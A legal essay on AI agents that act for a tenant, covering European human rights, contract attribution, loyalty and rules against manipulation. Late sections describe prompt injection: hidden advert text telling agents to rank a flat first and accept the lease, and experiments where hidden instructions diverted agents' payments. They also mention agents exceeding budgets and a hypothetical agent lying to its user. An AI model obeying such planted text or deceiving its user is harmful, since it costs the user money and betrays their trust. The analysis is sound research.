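Article 8 ECHR protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights corresponds to it, and Article 8 of the Charter adds a separate right to data protection. If Ana asks the agent to read her mail and it reads only what the search requires, she has little ground for complaint. These rights matter when the agent or its provider goes further, for example by building a profile of her health and finances, or by sending a landlord a medical letter to explain a gap in her income.

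Pretty v United Kingdom (2002) did much to link Article 8 with personal autonomy. Diane Pretty was paralysed by motor neurone disease and could not end her life without help. She wanted an assurance that the authorities would not prosecute her husband if he helped her. The Court noted that no earlier case had established a right to self-determination under Article 8, but it treated personal autonomy as an important principle for interpreting the article. It would not rule out that the ban on assisted suicide interfered with her private life. She still lost, because the Court accepted that the ban was justified to protect vulnerable people.

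Pretty is relevant to delegation because it concerned a choice that a person could carry out only through somebody else. If a state banned a tenant who is losing his sight from using an AI agent for his correspondence, he could argue from this case that the state must justify the ban, but the case would not give him a general right to an AI agent.

Article 9 ECHR and Article 10 of the Charter protect freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people manifest a belief, but not the belief itself. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report to the Framework Convention links this freedom to agency, which it defines in a passage on democracy as the "capacity to form an opinion and act on it". An AI agent that has read years of someone's mail can infer their politics, religion and worries, and it also selects what they see next.

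There is little law on private manipulation of opinion. In Kokkinakis v Greece (1993), which concerned a Jehovah's Witness convicted of proselytism, the Court distinguished ordinary religious persuasion from improper pressure on people in distress or need. By analogy, an agent may recommend a more expensive flat, but it comes closer to improper pressure if it learns from Ana's mail that she must leave her home by Friday and uses this to rush her. This is only an analogy. According to the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its Steering Committee for Human Rights drafted, the Court has yet to address AI directly, although it has ruled on technologies with AI features, such as facial recognition.

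Freedom of expression (Article 10 ECHR, Article 11 of the Charter) covers both receiving and imparting information. An agent can affect both, by hiding listings from Ana and by writing in her name. If it assures a landlord that she has no plans for children, it attributes to her a statement about her private life that she never chose to make. Her complaint would normally fall under contract, consumer or data protection law, because Article 10 mainly protects people against public authorities.

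The same is true of the right to property, which Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the ECHR and Article 17 of the Charter protect. The 1,200-euro deposit belonged to Ana, but no state took it from her. When private parties dispute property, the state's duty is mostly to provide courts that can decide the case fairly, as the European Court of Human Rights held in Sovtransavto Holding v Ukraine (2002).

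The ECHR has no provision on consumer protection. Article 38 of the Charter requires EU policies to ensure a high level of it, but this is a principle for legislators and courts, so Ana could not base a claim on it alone. Her claims come from directives and the national laws that implement them. The most useful is probably the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. In Asbeek Brusse (2013), the Court of Justice applied it to a residential lease between a commercial landlord and private tenants. It held that a national court that finds a penalty clause unfair must disregard the clause entirely, not just reduce the amount. This could help Ana with the penalty for leaving early.

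Using an agent might weaken this protection, because the directive covers only terms that were not individually negotiated. A landlord could argue that Ana's agent negotiated the lease. That argument should fail if the landlord drafted the penalty clause in advance and the agent merely accepted it, but it is stronger if two agents exchanged proposals. Ana also cannot rely on the fourteen-day right to withdraw from online purchases, because the EU's Consumer Rights Directive excludes residential leases.

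### The people Ana's agent deals with or affects

Landlords and companies also have rights. A private landlord has the same right to data protection as Ana, so an agent that searches for his debts and past disputes with tenants engages Article 8. Companies can rely on some Convention rights. The Council of Europe's handbook lists property, including intellectual property, and freedom of expression. Article 16 of the Charter also recognises the freedom to conduct a business. If Ana wants to know how the first landlord's system scored her, the system's seller may invoke trade secrecy, and a court or regulator would then have to weigh that interest against hers.

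A landlord who receives payslips for a tenant and their partner may assume that both will pay the rent, although the partner has promised nothing. Contract law deals with any loss this assumption causes, and human rights law adds little unless the dispute reaches a court.

When the agent sent on the payslip of Ana's partner, it interfered with the partner's privacy under Article 8 ECHR and Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter. A payslip shows a person's employer and salary, and in Germany it can also reveal their religion, because employers deduct church tax. Ana's permission to search her mailbox is not the partner's consent. Friends and relatives whose letters the agent reads have a similar privacy interest, and their letters may well be more intimate than a payslip.

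Equal treatment concerns both Ana and her rivals. Article 14 ECHR prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. Protocol No. 12 extends the ban to any right set forth by law, but only 20 of the 46 member states have ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's handbook. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination within the scope of EU law. The Racial Equality Directive is more practical for housing because it covers flats offered to the public and requires national law to bind private landlords. A separate directive covers sex discrimination in goods and services. A tenant who suffers discrimination because of age, disability or religion depends largely on national law.

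Discrimination can be unintentional. The handbook warns of proxies, which are apparently neutral data, such as postcodes or spending habits, that correlate with ethnicity or income. A landlord's scoring system could reject applicants from one district and so disadvantage one ethnic group. A delegator's agent can do the same. If Ana were letting a room instead of looking for one, her agent might discard applicants because of their names or addresses without telling her.

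Not every disadvantage is discrimination. If Ana's agent applies within seconds and reserves five viewings she does not need, slower applicants lose out, but being slow is not a protected characteristic. To establish discrimination, a rival would need to show that the practice disadvantages a protected group, such as older people or people with disabilities, and that nothing justifies it.

Article 6 ECHR guarantees a fair hearing when a tribunal determines someone's civil rights and obligations. It does not oblige a private landlord to hear Ana before rejecting her, but it becomes relevant if either of them goes to court over the lease. An agent could then miss a deadline, submit invented evidence or give one side a large advantage. The Council of Europe's handbook identifies this last risk in civil cases, where the parties may differ in money, digital skills and ability to use AI tools.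 Equality of arms, the part of Article 6 that concerns such imbalances, entitles each side to a reasonable opportunity to present its case, but not to equally good software.

Article 13 ECHR guarantees an effective remedy to people with an arguable claim that someone has violated their Convention rights. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees both an effective remedy and a fair hearing where rights under EU law are at stake. The partner may have the stronger complaint but be less likely to bring it, since nobody has told them that a stranger has their payslips.

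The rights that the agent's applications touch can be listed person by person:

| Person | What the agent's application does | ECHR | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Discloses her documents, exposes her to a scoring system and commits her money | Articles 8 and 14; Protocol No. 1 | Articles 7, 8, 17, 21 and 38 |
| Her partner | Sends payslips to a stranger without asking | Articles 8 and 13 | Articles 7, 8 and 47 |
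| The landlord who accepts | May give a false picture of who will pay | Article 6 and Protocol No. 1, if a dispute follows | Articles 16, 17 and 47 |
| The landlord who refuses | May lead to a demand to explain the scoring | Protocol No. 1, for trade secrets | Articles 16 and 17 |
| Rival applicants | Competes with them, possibly under the same biased scoring | Article 14 with another right, or Protocol No. 12 | Article 21 |

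An act can affect a right without violating it, because states may restrict most of these rights for good reasons and the rights can conflict. The table does not show who is accountable for a violation.

### Why the ECHR does not bind companies directly

Under Article 1 of the ECHR, only states undertake to secure the Convention's rights, so Article 34 allows complaints only against states. The Strasbourg court therefore cannot hear a complaint against the firm behind Ana's agent.

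The Court has filled part of the gap with positive obligations, which require states to protect people actively as well as not interfere with them. Bărbulescu v Romania (2017) shows how this works between private parties. A private company monitored an engineer's messages at work, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. He sued in Romania and lost. In Strasbourg, where the company was not a party to the case, the Grand Chamber found that Romania had violated Article 8 because its courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him, how far the monitoring went and whether less intrusive means would have been enough.

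The partner could make a similar argument. If a data protection authority and then the national courts dismissed the partner's complaint solely because Ana had given the agent access to her mailbox, they would have ignored the interests of the partner, whose payslips were in it. The state might be held responsible for that.

The duty has limits. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, a state is responsible if its authorities knew or should have known of a real risk and failed to take reasonably available measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome. States generally have wide discretion in regulating business, but less where a particularly intimate aspect of private life is at stake. One agent's mistake in forwarding a document would hardly prove that a state had failed in its duty. The case against the state would be much stronger if providers routinely let agents disclose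 medical letters and the authorities ignored repeated complaints.

The handbook goes further in one passage, stating that states must protect people through mandatory human rights due diligence for companies and oversight throughout an AI system's life. It cites no judgment for this and is not binding. The passage may indicate where the law is going, but a claimant could not yet rely on it with much confidence.

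A successful complaint to the European Court of Human Rights usually ends in a ruling years later, after the national courts have finished with the case, and the state pays any compensation. EU law, chiefly the GDPR, can be enforced against the company more quickly. Some rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights can also apply between private parties. In Egenberger (2018), the EU Court of Justice held that a job applicant suing a private employer could rely directly on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination, in a field that EU law covers.

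### The choice in Article 3 of the Framework Convention

The first drafts of the Council of Europe's AI treaty would have partly closed the gap. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, compares the published versions in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The June 2022 draft covered AI activities by both public and private actors. It used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", and it gave an "AI subject", roughly a person whom a system affects, specific rights such as access to the relevant records. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed all these terms and most of the specific rights.

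Article 3 requires states to address the risks from private actors, such as Ana's landlord and the provider of her agent, but lets them choose between two methods. They may apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these actors, as Norway and the EU have declared they will, or take "other appropriate measures", which Ukraine chose according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. States can change their choice later, but they do not have this choice for firms working for public authorities, such as one that allocates social housing under a contract with a city.

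Stoyanova finds it hard to tell the two options apart in practice. The Council of Europe's explanatory report allows states to meet the duty through administrative and even voluntary measures, without new legislation. A government might therefore cite a code of conduct that agent providers wrote for themselves. The government would still have a duty to address the risks, but a tenant would have no specific right to invoke against the provider.

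Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, particularly by regulating private actors only indirectly. Civil society groups blamed the participation of countries such as the United States for weakening the safeguards. The record does not show whether this is true, because the negotiations were confidential and the states' positions remain unpublished.

The looser text can be defended. In 2020, the committee that studied the feasibility of a treaty thought that detailed duties might be premature, that states would join a general framework more readily, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. But by late October 2026, the compromise still did not bind the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

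Stoyanova argues that Article 3 of the treaty creates positive obligations to regulate private actors, much as the ECHR does. She also expects the treaty's principles, including individual autonomy, to influence human rights law, because the Strasbourg court often consults other treaties when it interprets the Convention. This influence would help people in Ana's position indirectly and probably slowly. The Council of Europe's explanatory report expressly states that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights, and Stoyanova criticises the treaty for saying too little about what the existing ones require of AI.

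### Can handing over a task waive a right?

If Ana complained, the provider might reply that she freely gave the agent her mail, documents and money. Legally, this would be an argument that she waived her rights. The Strasbourg court allows people to waive some Convention rights if the waiver is voluntary, informed and unequivocal and does not conflict with an important public interest. It also requires safeguards in proportion to what the person gives up.

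Three cases show how strictly the Court can apply these conditions. In Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland (2018), the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had accepted arbitration in place of the ordinary courts. The Court found that she had not accepted freely, because she could not otherwise have competed professionally. A tenant might make a similar argument if every landlord in a city accepted applications only through agents that imposed the same terms.

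D.H. and Others v Czech Republic (2007) concerned Roma children whom the authorities had placed in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. Their parents had signed consent forms, but the Court was not satisfied that this was informed consent, because the forms were already filled in and did not explain the alternatives. It added that nobody could waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination, since a waiver would conflict with an important public interest. If Ana's agent ticked a box that allowed a landlord to score applicants by ethnic origin, the tick would not make the scoring lawful.

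In Sejdovic v Italy (2006), which concerned a man convicted in his absence, the Court said that conduct can imply a waiver only if the person could reasonably have foreseen its consequences. Ana could foresee that the agent would read her mail, but she could hardly foresee every clause it might accept.

When Ana let the agent read her mail for the search, she was exercising control over it, just as people who show a friend a letter exercise their right to decide who reads it. They keep that right and can object if the friend copies the letter to a stranger. Much of what Ana did was therefore not a waiver. Whether she validly agreed to what the provider then did with her data is a question of consent.

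A real waiver could arise if the lease contained an arbitration clause under which Ana gave up her access to the ordinary courts. Her instruction to "find and secure a flat" does not mention courts, so it seems unlikely to waive this right unequivocally. She also learns nothing about the clause when the agent accepts it. The agent's acceptance could perhaps count as her waiver if she had expressly authorised such clauses after learning what they meant.

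People should not always have to waive their rights in person. Litigants settle cases through lawyers, and someone who depends on assistance should likewise be able to waive rights through an agent. The doctrine does not prevent this, as long as the decision to give up the right can be traced to the person. In Ana's case, the decision cannot be traced to her. She may still owe rent under the lease, because contract law has its own tests for when another's act binds a person, and a contract can be valid even if a waiver in it is not.

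She also cannot waive her partner's rights, even though they share a household, because those rights belong to the partner. In Suda v Czech Republic (2010), the Court found a violation of Article 6 because an arbitration clause that others had agreed to kept a minority shareholder from going to the ordinary courts.

### What recent Council of Europe texts add on autonomy and agents

*The Human Line* (2025), from the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, explicitly mentions AI agents, which it describes as systems that sense and act on their environment to achieve goals. It summarises a two-day meeting in May 2025 at which Commissioner Michael O'Flaherty consulted twelve outside experts, mostly academics, with others from Microsoft, the Holy See and the EU Fundamental Rights Agency. It warns that agentic AI with little or no oversight could have "profound adverse social consequences",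 especially in military and security settings, and links agents' lack of transparency to the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. It also says that people should always have the right to challenge decisions made by machines.

On autonomy, the experts were more worried about profiling. They described "data cages", in which language models combine what people have posted, willingly or not, and predict what those people will buy or how they will react. They thought this can leave people with less power over their own choices. An agent with access to a mailbox has far better material for profiling than a company that relies on public posts. The experts also feared that people who rely on AI for everyday decisions might lose the ability to judge and reason independently.

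The Commissioner's conclusions are more optimistic than the discussion. The Commissioner considers Europe's current rules sufficient to address the risks that emerging AI poses to human rights, and sees applying them as the main difficulty. But the Commissioner also calls for a liability framework for general-purpose AI in sensitive areas, and the summary gives "life assistants" as an example of technology whose harms need one. These positions are hard to reconcile in Ana's case, because an agent that finds flats and signs leases is a life assistant by most definitions. If nobody can yet say who is liable for the agent's mistakes, the current rules are sufficient only in principle.

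The April 2026 handbook from the Council of Europe's Steering Committee advises officials on AI in public services such as courts, welfare and schools. Its chapter on general principles repeats the Framework Convention's idea that people should control how AI affects their lives, but does not discuss agents that act for private individuals. Some of the handbook's points still apply to them. Of the types of AI output it lists, "decisions" involve the least human participation, because the system changes its environment directly. The handbook also warns that overreliance on AI can shift responsibility onto the system, and that victims may not know which of several firms in a supply chain to hold responsible. Ana would face this problem if the firm that sold her the agent blamed the company that built the model.

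### Assessing the effects on rights in advance

Most of the rights above help people only after something has gone wrong. An impact assessment is meant to identify harm to their rights before anyone uses the system. Three instruments provide for such assessments, but each excludes many systems or firms.

Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take into account how severe and how likely the harm is and, where appropriate, the perspective of the people whose rights are at stake. They must also continue throughout the system's life. But a state may meet the duty by sorting systems into risk classes in its legislation, and it may limit assessments by individual firms to certain categories. The treaty does not cover national security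 activities, national defence or most research before a system's release, and as of December 2026 it is not in force.

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for carrying out such an assessment. It begins with a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), which helps users gather information about a system's setting, design and deployment and identify possible risks. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) reported in February that the Committee of Ministers had approved these materials. They are meant for companies as well as public bodies. A serious context analysis for an agent like Ana's would have to take into account that mailboxes contain other people's letters. However, the Council of Europe describes the methodology as neither mandatory nor legally binding.

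Article 27 of the AI Act is binding but narrow. It requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight arrangements, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, or most private employers, even though recruitment systems count as high-risk.

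The landlord who rejected Ana may fall under this duty. According to the Act's recitals, credit scoring is high-risk partly because it can determine access to housing. The recitals also list housing among the public services that private firms provide. A company that runs social housing or a commercial landlord whose system evaluates applicants' creditworthiness would probably have to carry out an assessment. A landlord who ranks applicants only by how tidy their current flats look in photographs might not have to.

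Stoyanova also points to the exceptions in Article 6(3), under which a system in a listed area does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". She considers these exceptions ambiguous enough to undermine the Act's classification. They should not help the seller of a tenant-scoring system, since a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. The postponement will help the seller more, because deployers do not have to carry out their assessments, which the Commissioner's experts called "crucial", before December 2027.

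Article 27 does not apply to the provider of Ana's agent, because the duty falls on deployers of high-risk systems and searching for a flat is not a high-risk use. It does not apply to Ana either, because she is a private individual. The data protection impact assessment in Article 35 of the GDPR is more promising for the partner. It already applies to private controllers whenever processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, even if those people are not customers. A provider that lets its agent search whole mailboxes would struggle to explain why it did not need an assessment.

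## Authority and loyalty: when an agent's act counts as yours, and whose interest it serves

Ana told her agent to "find and secure a flat", and it agreed to a lease that she has never read. She owes the landlord the rent and the exit penalty only if that agreement counts as hers. Human rights law leaves this question to contract law, which in Europe is mostly national. A court can treat the agent as a tool, so that everything it does counts as its user's act, or as a representative with limited authority. The choice matters most when an agent does something its user did not authorise.

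An agent can act within its authority and still serve someone else's interest. For example, an agent asked to find a flat could choose one because the landlord pays the agent's provider a commission, or because the advertisement contains hidden instructions for AI systems.

### A tool, or a representative with limits

In 2012 the German Federal Court of Justice decided a case in which an airline's website had automatically confirmed a flight for a passenger whose name the customer had entered as "still unknown". The court held that the confirmation came from the airline, not from its computer, and should be read as a reasonable human customer would understand it. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) extend this idea by attributing automated decisions in general to the system's operator.

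Treating the agent as a tool is simple and protects counterparties. A landlord who receives an acceptance from Ana's account need not ask what she told her software, and the risk falls on the person who chose to use the agent and benefits from it. If the agent exceeds her mandate, Ana is still bound, much as she would be by a typing error. To cancel the contract, she would have to rely on the law of mistake. German law lets someone who typed the wrong figure cancel if they compensate the other side for having relied on the contract, but it generally doesn't let someone cancel because they misjudged a deal. An agent's acceptance of a bad clause is arguably a misjudgement, so Ana might not be able to cancel.

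A representative, by contrast, binds the person they represent only within their authority. Under Article 1156 of the French Civil Code, nobody can enforce a contract against a person whose representative exceeded their powers, unless the other party legitimately believed the representative had the authority to make it, in particular because of what the represented person said or did. The represented person can also approve the contract afterwards. On this approach, Ana's limits have legal force, at least if the landlord had no good reason to think the agent's authority went further.

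Under German law, a human representative who acts without authority is liable to the counterparty, but an AI agent has no assets and nobody can sue it. The loss would stay with the landlord unless the law moved it to the provider. The landlord also has no letter of authority to inspect, although agents could in principle disclose their mandates in a form that counterparties can check.

Treating an AI agent as a tool and treating it as a representative will lead to similar results in many disputes. Under the tool approach, the law of mistake can release the delegator from an act they did not intend, while under the representative approach, the protection of appearances can bind them to an act they did not authorise. The results differ when the delegator did nothing to suggest that the agent had wider authority and the counterparty had no reason for suspicion. The delegator then bears the loss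 if the court treats the agent as a tool, but the counterparty bears it if the court treats the agent as a representative.

### Model rules for contracts made by agents

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. States can enact a model law with or without changes, but it binds nobody until they do.

UNCITRAL starts by treating an automated system as a tool. A contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. The parties may agree in advance how to attribute the system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

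Both conditions must hold. A landlord who receives an offer of 12,000 euros a month for a flat advertised at 1,200 should realise that something has gone wrong, but one whose standard lease has always contained an exit penalty has much less reason to suspect that this tenant did not expect it.

Knowledge is harder to establish when software acts on both sides. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the deals, and the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. Since the programs were deterministic, the majority asked what the programmer of the program that profited had known or believed when he wrote it. A court could not easily apply this test to an agent built on a language model, because nobody writes its individual offers in advance.

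The UNCITRAL text creates no general duty to disclose that a system is automated, but it leaves in place other laws that require disclosure or protect consumers. The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European legislation, has written rules specifically for consumers. Its fellows adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The 25 articles cover the design and supply of "digital assistants", the contracts consumers make with their help, and the supplier's liability to third parties.

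The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules Webinar II* explains several articles of the rules. Under Article 6, suppliers must let consumers confirm or object to a contract, or else let them opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's acts count as the consumer's own. Consumers must also be able to switch the assistant off, but this stops only future acts.

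The European rules differ from UNCITRAL's text mainly by placing duties on the supplier, the only party that can redesign the agent. If Ana's provider had followed Article 6, a dispute about what she expected might never have arisen. The institute has since turned to contracts between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for those contracts.

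None of these texts is EU law, and existing EU law leaves basic points unsettled. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, summarises a July 2026 paper written for it by Christoph Busch, a law professor who helped to draft the institute's rules. EU law requires people who buy online to acknowledge explicitly that they must pay, and Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. He also notes that many rules assume that a human is looking at a screen, while agents can deal directly with a trader's computer systems. By some estimates, agents could handle 10% to 20% of e-commerce transactions by 2030, so these unsettled points may affect many contracts.

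### Loyalty

Loyalty is the duty to act in the delegator's interest rather than that of the agent's provider or anyone who pays the provider. An agent can respect every limit in its mandate without being loyal. Ana authorised her agent to take any suitable flat, so it would stay within its mandate even if it chose between two suitable flats according to which one earned the provider a commission.

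The argument for a legal duty of loyalty starts from the fact that users cannot see everything an agent does. Ana sees the flat that the agent secured but not the several hundred it passed over, so she would hardly notice a bias towards landlords who pay the provider. Providers therefore lose few customers through disloyalty, and competition does little to correct it. The agent also holds information that would be useful to a landlord, such as the highest rent she could afford.

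Legislators have long required loyalty from people in comparable positions. The EU's 1986 directive on commercial agents requires agents who negotiate sales for a business to look after that business's interests and to act dutifully and in good faith. Under EU investment law, an adviser who claims to be independent may not keep commissions from the firms whose products they recommend. In the United States, Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law.

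Current EU consumer law requires traders who show consumers search results to disclose which ones someone has paid to rank higher. But an agent that picks one flat and accepts the lease may never show its user any results.

A broad duty to serve a person's "best interest" requires someone to decide what that interest is. Ana might want the cheapest, quickest or brightest flat, and a provider could use the duty to override her wishes. This objection is much weaker against a narrow duty that stops the provider's own gains from influencing the choice, because a court can examine whether a commission affected the ranking without deciding which flat was best for Ana.

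Commissions can pay for agents that are free to use, so banning commissions might leave poorer people without an agent. However, a landlord who pays a commission may recover it through the rent, and tenants would then be paying for the free service without knowing it. Disclosing the commission would at least let tenants compare the service with others.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal, doubting that a company could be loyal to its users while its duties to shareholders pushed it to profit from those users' data. They preferred to regulate the business model directly. Their criticism applies strongly to an agent financed by advertising, and less to one whose users pay for it, because its provider earns money by keeping them satisfied.

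A duty of loyalty can also conflict with duties to other people. The partner's payslips presumably improved Ana's application, so an agent that served only her interests would have sent them. A lawyer must serve the client but may not mislead the court, and a law on loyal agents would need similar limits to protect third parties' rights and ensure honesty towards counterparties.

### What agents do when they shop and negotiate

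Experiments suggest that agents can serve their users badly even when no commission is involved. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent received a request, such as finding a restaurant with particular dishes and facilities, then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid. The researchers measured how much the purchases were worth to the customers, minus the price.

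The strongest models came close to the best possible result, but only when the search function returned suitable businesses. When agents received up to 100 search results instead of a handful, most still contacted only a few businesses, and customers' results tended to get worse. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. A fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. If Ana's agent had this bias, it would favour the landlord whose software replied fastest.

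The team also let some businesses cheat, using invented credentials, false claims of popularity, warnings about competitors, or hidden text that instructed the customer's agent to ignore its task. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. The hidden instructions diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the cheating businesses. The customers and businesses were synthetic, and the models are now more than a year old. The difference between the models still matters because a user who sees only that the task is complete cannot tell whether the model is easily manipulated.

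Position and wording also influence agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested shopping agents in a mock online store, randomly varying the order of the products, their prices, ratings and labels. The order was unrelated to quality, yet it changed what the agents bought, and different models favoured different positions. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the store endorsed. When another AI system made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the buyers' agents, sales of that product could increase considerably.

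In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents negotiate over real consumer products, with a budget for the buyer and a wholesale price for the seller. Agents running on stronger models got better terms for their side. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable prices, and both would count as acts outside the mandate.

Anthropic tested this with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with 100 dollars to spend, and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In parallel rounds, some participants had a weaker model without knowing it. They got worse deals on average, but rated them about as fair as the other participants rated theirs. The participants were colleagues trading second-hand items, so the stakes were low and nobody had much reason to cheat. If tenants are equally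 unaware of such differences, a weaker agent could leave them paying higher rent without seeing any reason to complain.

### The law against manipulation

On 13 February 2019, before AI agents were in common use, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. The Committee, which represents the member states' governments, warned that finely targeted and subconscious persuasion can affect people's "cognitive autonomy" and their right to form opinions and take independent decisions. It asked states to consider protection beyond data protection law and to open a public debate on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins. The declaration is not binding and does not define the boundary between the two.

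Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act does draw one, and it has applied since February 2025. It prohibits a practice only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
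4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Suppose Ana's provider wanted its commission and designed the agent to tell her, falsely, that three other applicants were about to sign. The provider uses an AI system, and the lie is a deceptive technique. If she agreed to a lease she would otherwise have refused, the third and fourth elements are probably present too. The fifth, significant harm, is the most difficult to establish. Months of rent and a heavy penalty might qualify for a tenant with little money, but an extra 20 euros a month hardly would.

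A claimant does not have to prove that the provider intended harm, because the effect is enough. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend the ban to systems that learned manipulative behaviour in training, even if the provider did not intend it, although the word "purposefully" could be read to exclude them. Lawful ordinary advertising remains permitted, so most commercial steering by agents will fall below the Act's threshold and be left to consumer law.

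### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, keeping its substance and adding new rules on digital practices. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a product of the market before the data and attention economy. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. Ana therefore cannot rely on them in December 2026.

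The proposed Digital Fairness Act covers AI agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the main provisions. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can, without human intervention, make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts. The definition does not depend on the AI Act, as Dolejš notes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, so it may include simple shopping tools with fixed rules. It also covers systems whose users approve every purchase.

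Under Article 26, a trader who offers such a system to consumers would have to let them choose at first use whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts according to their own criteria, such as a maximum price, or none. They could change this choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the system would have to present key information, including the price and the trader's identity. Financial services are excluded, and Article 27 relaxes some information duties when both sides use automated systems. The recitals state that people who use an agent do not waive their consumer rights, even if they chose to confirm nothing.

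Article 26(4)(b) comes closest to a duty of loyalty. If the provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the trader, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". An agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Busch, quoted by Dolejš, sees the purpose as preventing agents from becoming "double agents".

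The rule is narrower than a full duty of loyalty, since the provider may still propose the worse flat if it discloses the commission and Ana agrees. It also covers only conflicts of interest, not errors. The agents in Microsoft's market that took the first offer had no such conflict, so the rule would not require a provider to interrupt the user just because its agent did the same.

A breach of Article 26 would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for certain cross-border infringements. But none of the duties in the briefing determines whether a contract binds the consumer when the agent ignores the chosen setting, so a consumer who complained about the provider could still have to dispute a lease. This would be a serious omission, because CERRE had named the validity of agents' contracts as the first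 matter for policymakers to settle.

The broader criticism is that the proposal leaves too much to users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes its ban on ten manipulative design practices but objects that companies could meet the rules on addictive features largely by providing an off switch. She expects this to frustrate users as cookie banners did. Her article does not analyse the rules on agents, but the objection partly applies to them, because Article 26 also relies on people to choose well among settings. Article 26's rule on commissions is stronger because users cannot switch it off. On the day the proposal was published, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, left open whether it would deliver a high level of protection in relation to agents.

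### Does deceiving an agent deceive the person?

The landlord's advertisement could include instructions, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to rank this flat first and accept the lease at once. Ana would not see them, but her agent would read them. This attack is called prompt injection. According to CERRE, EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but offers no equivalent protection to the agents that act for them.

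The argument against equating the two is that deception produces a false belief in someone's mind, and Ana believed nothing about the advertisement. Legislators have faced this problem before in criminal law. German fraud law requires the deception of a human being, so in 1986 the legislature created a separate offence of computer fraud. In the United Kingdom, the Fraud Act 2006 makes clear that a false representation can consist of data submitted to a machine. Both reforms suggest that legislators cannot rely on courts to extend the old wording to machines.

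The wording of the manipulation rules raises similar doubts. A static advertisement is not an AI system, so hidden text in it falls outside Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. If the landlord's agent lied to Ana's agent, an AI system would be involved. But the Act protects a person's ability to make an informed decision, and Ana would not be making one at that moment. Article 10(1) of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". The second phrase is more likely to cover Ana's case, because what she buys through an agent is arguably still her economic behaviour.

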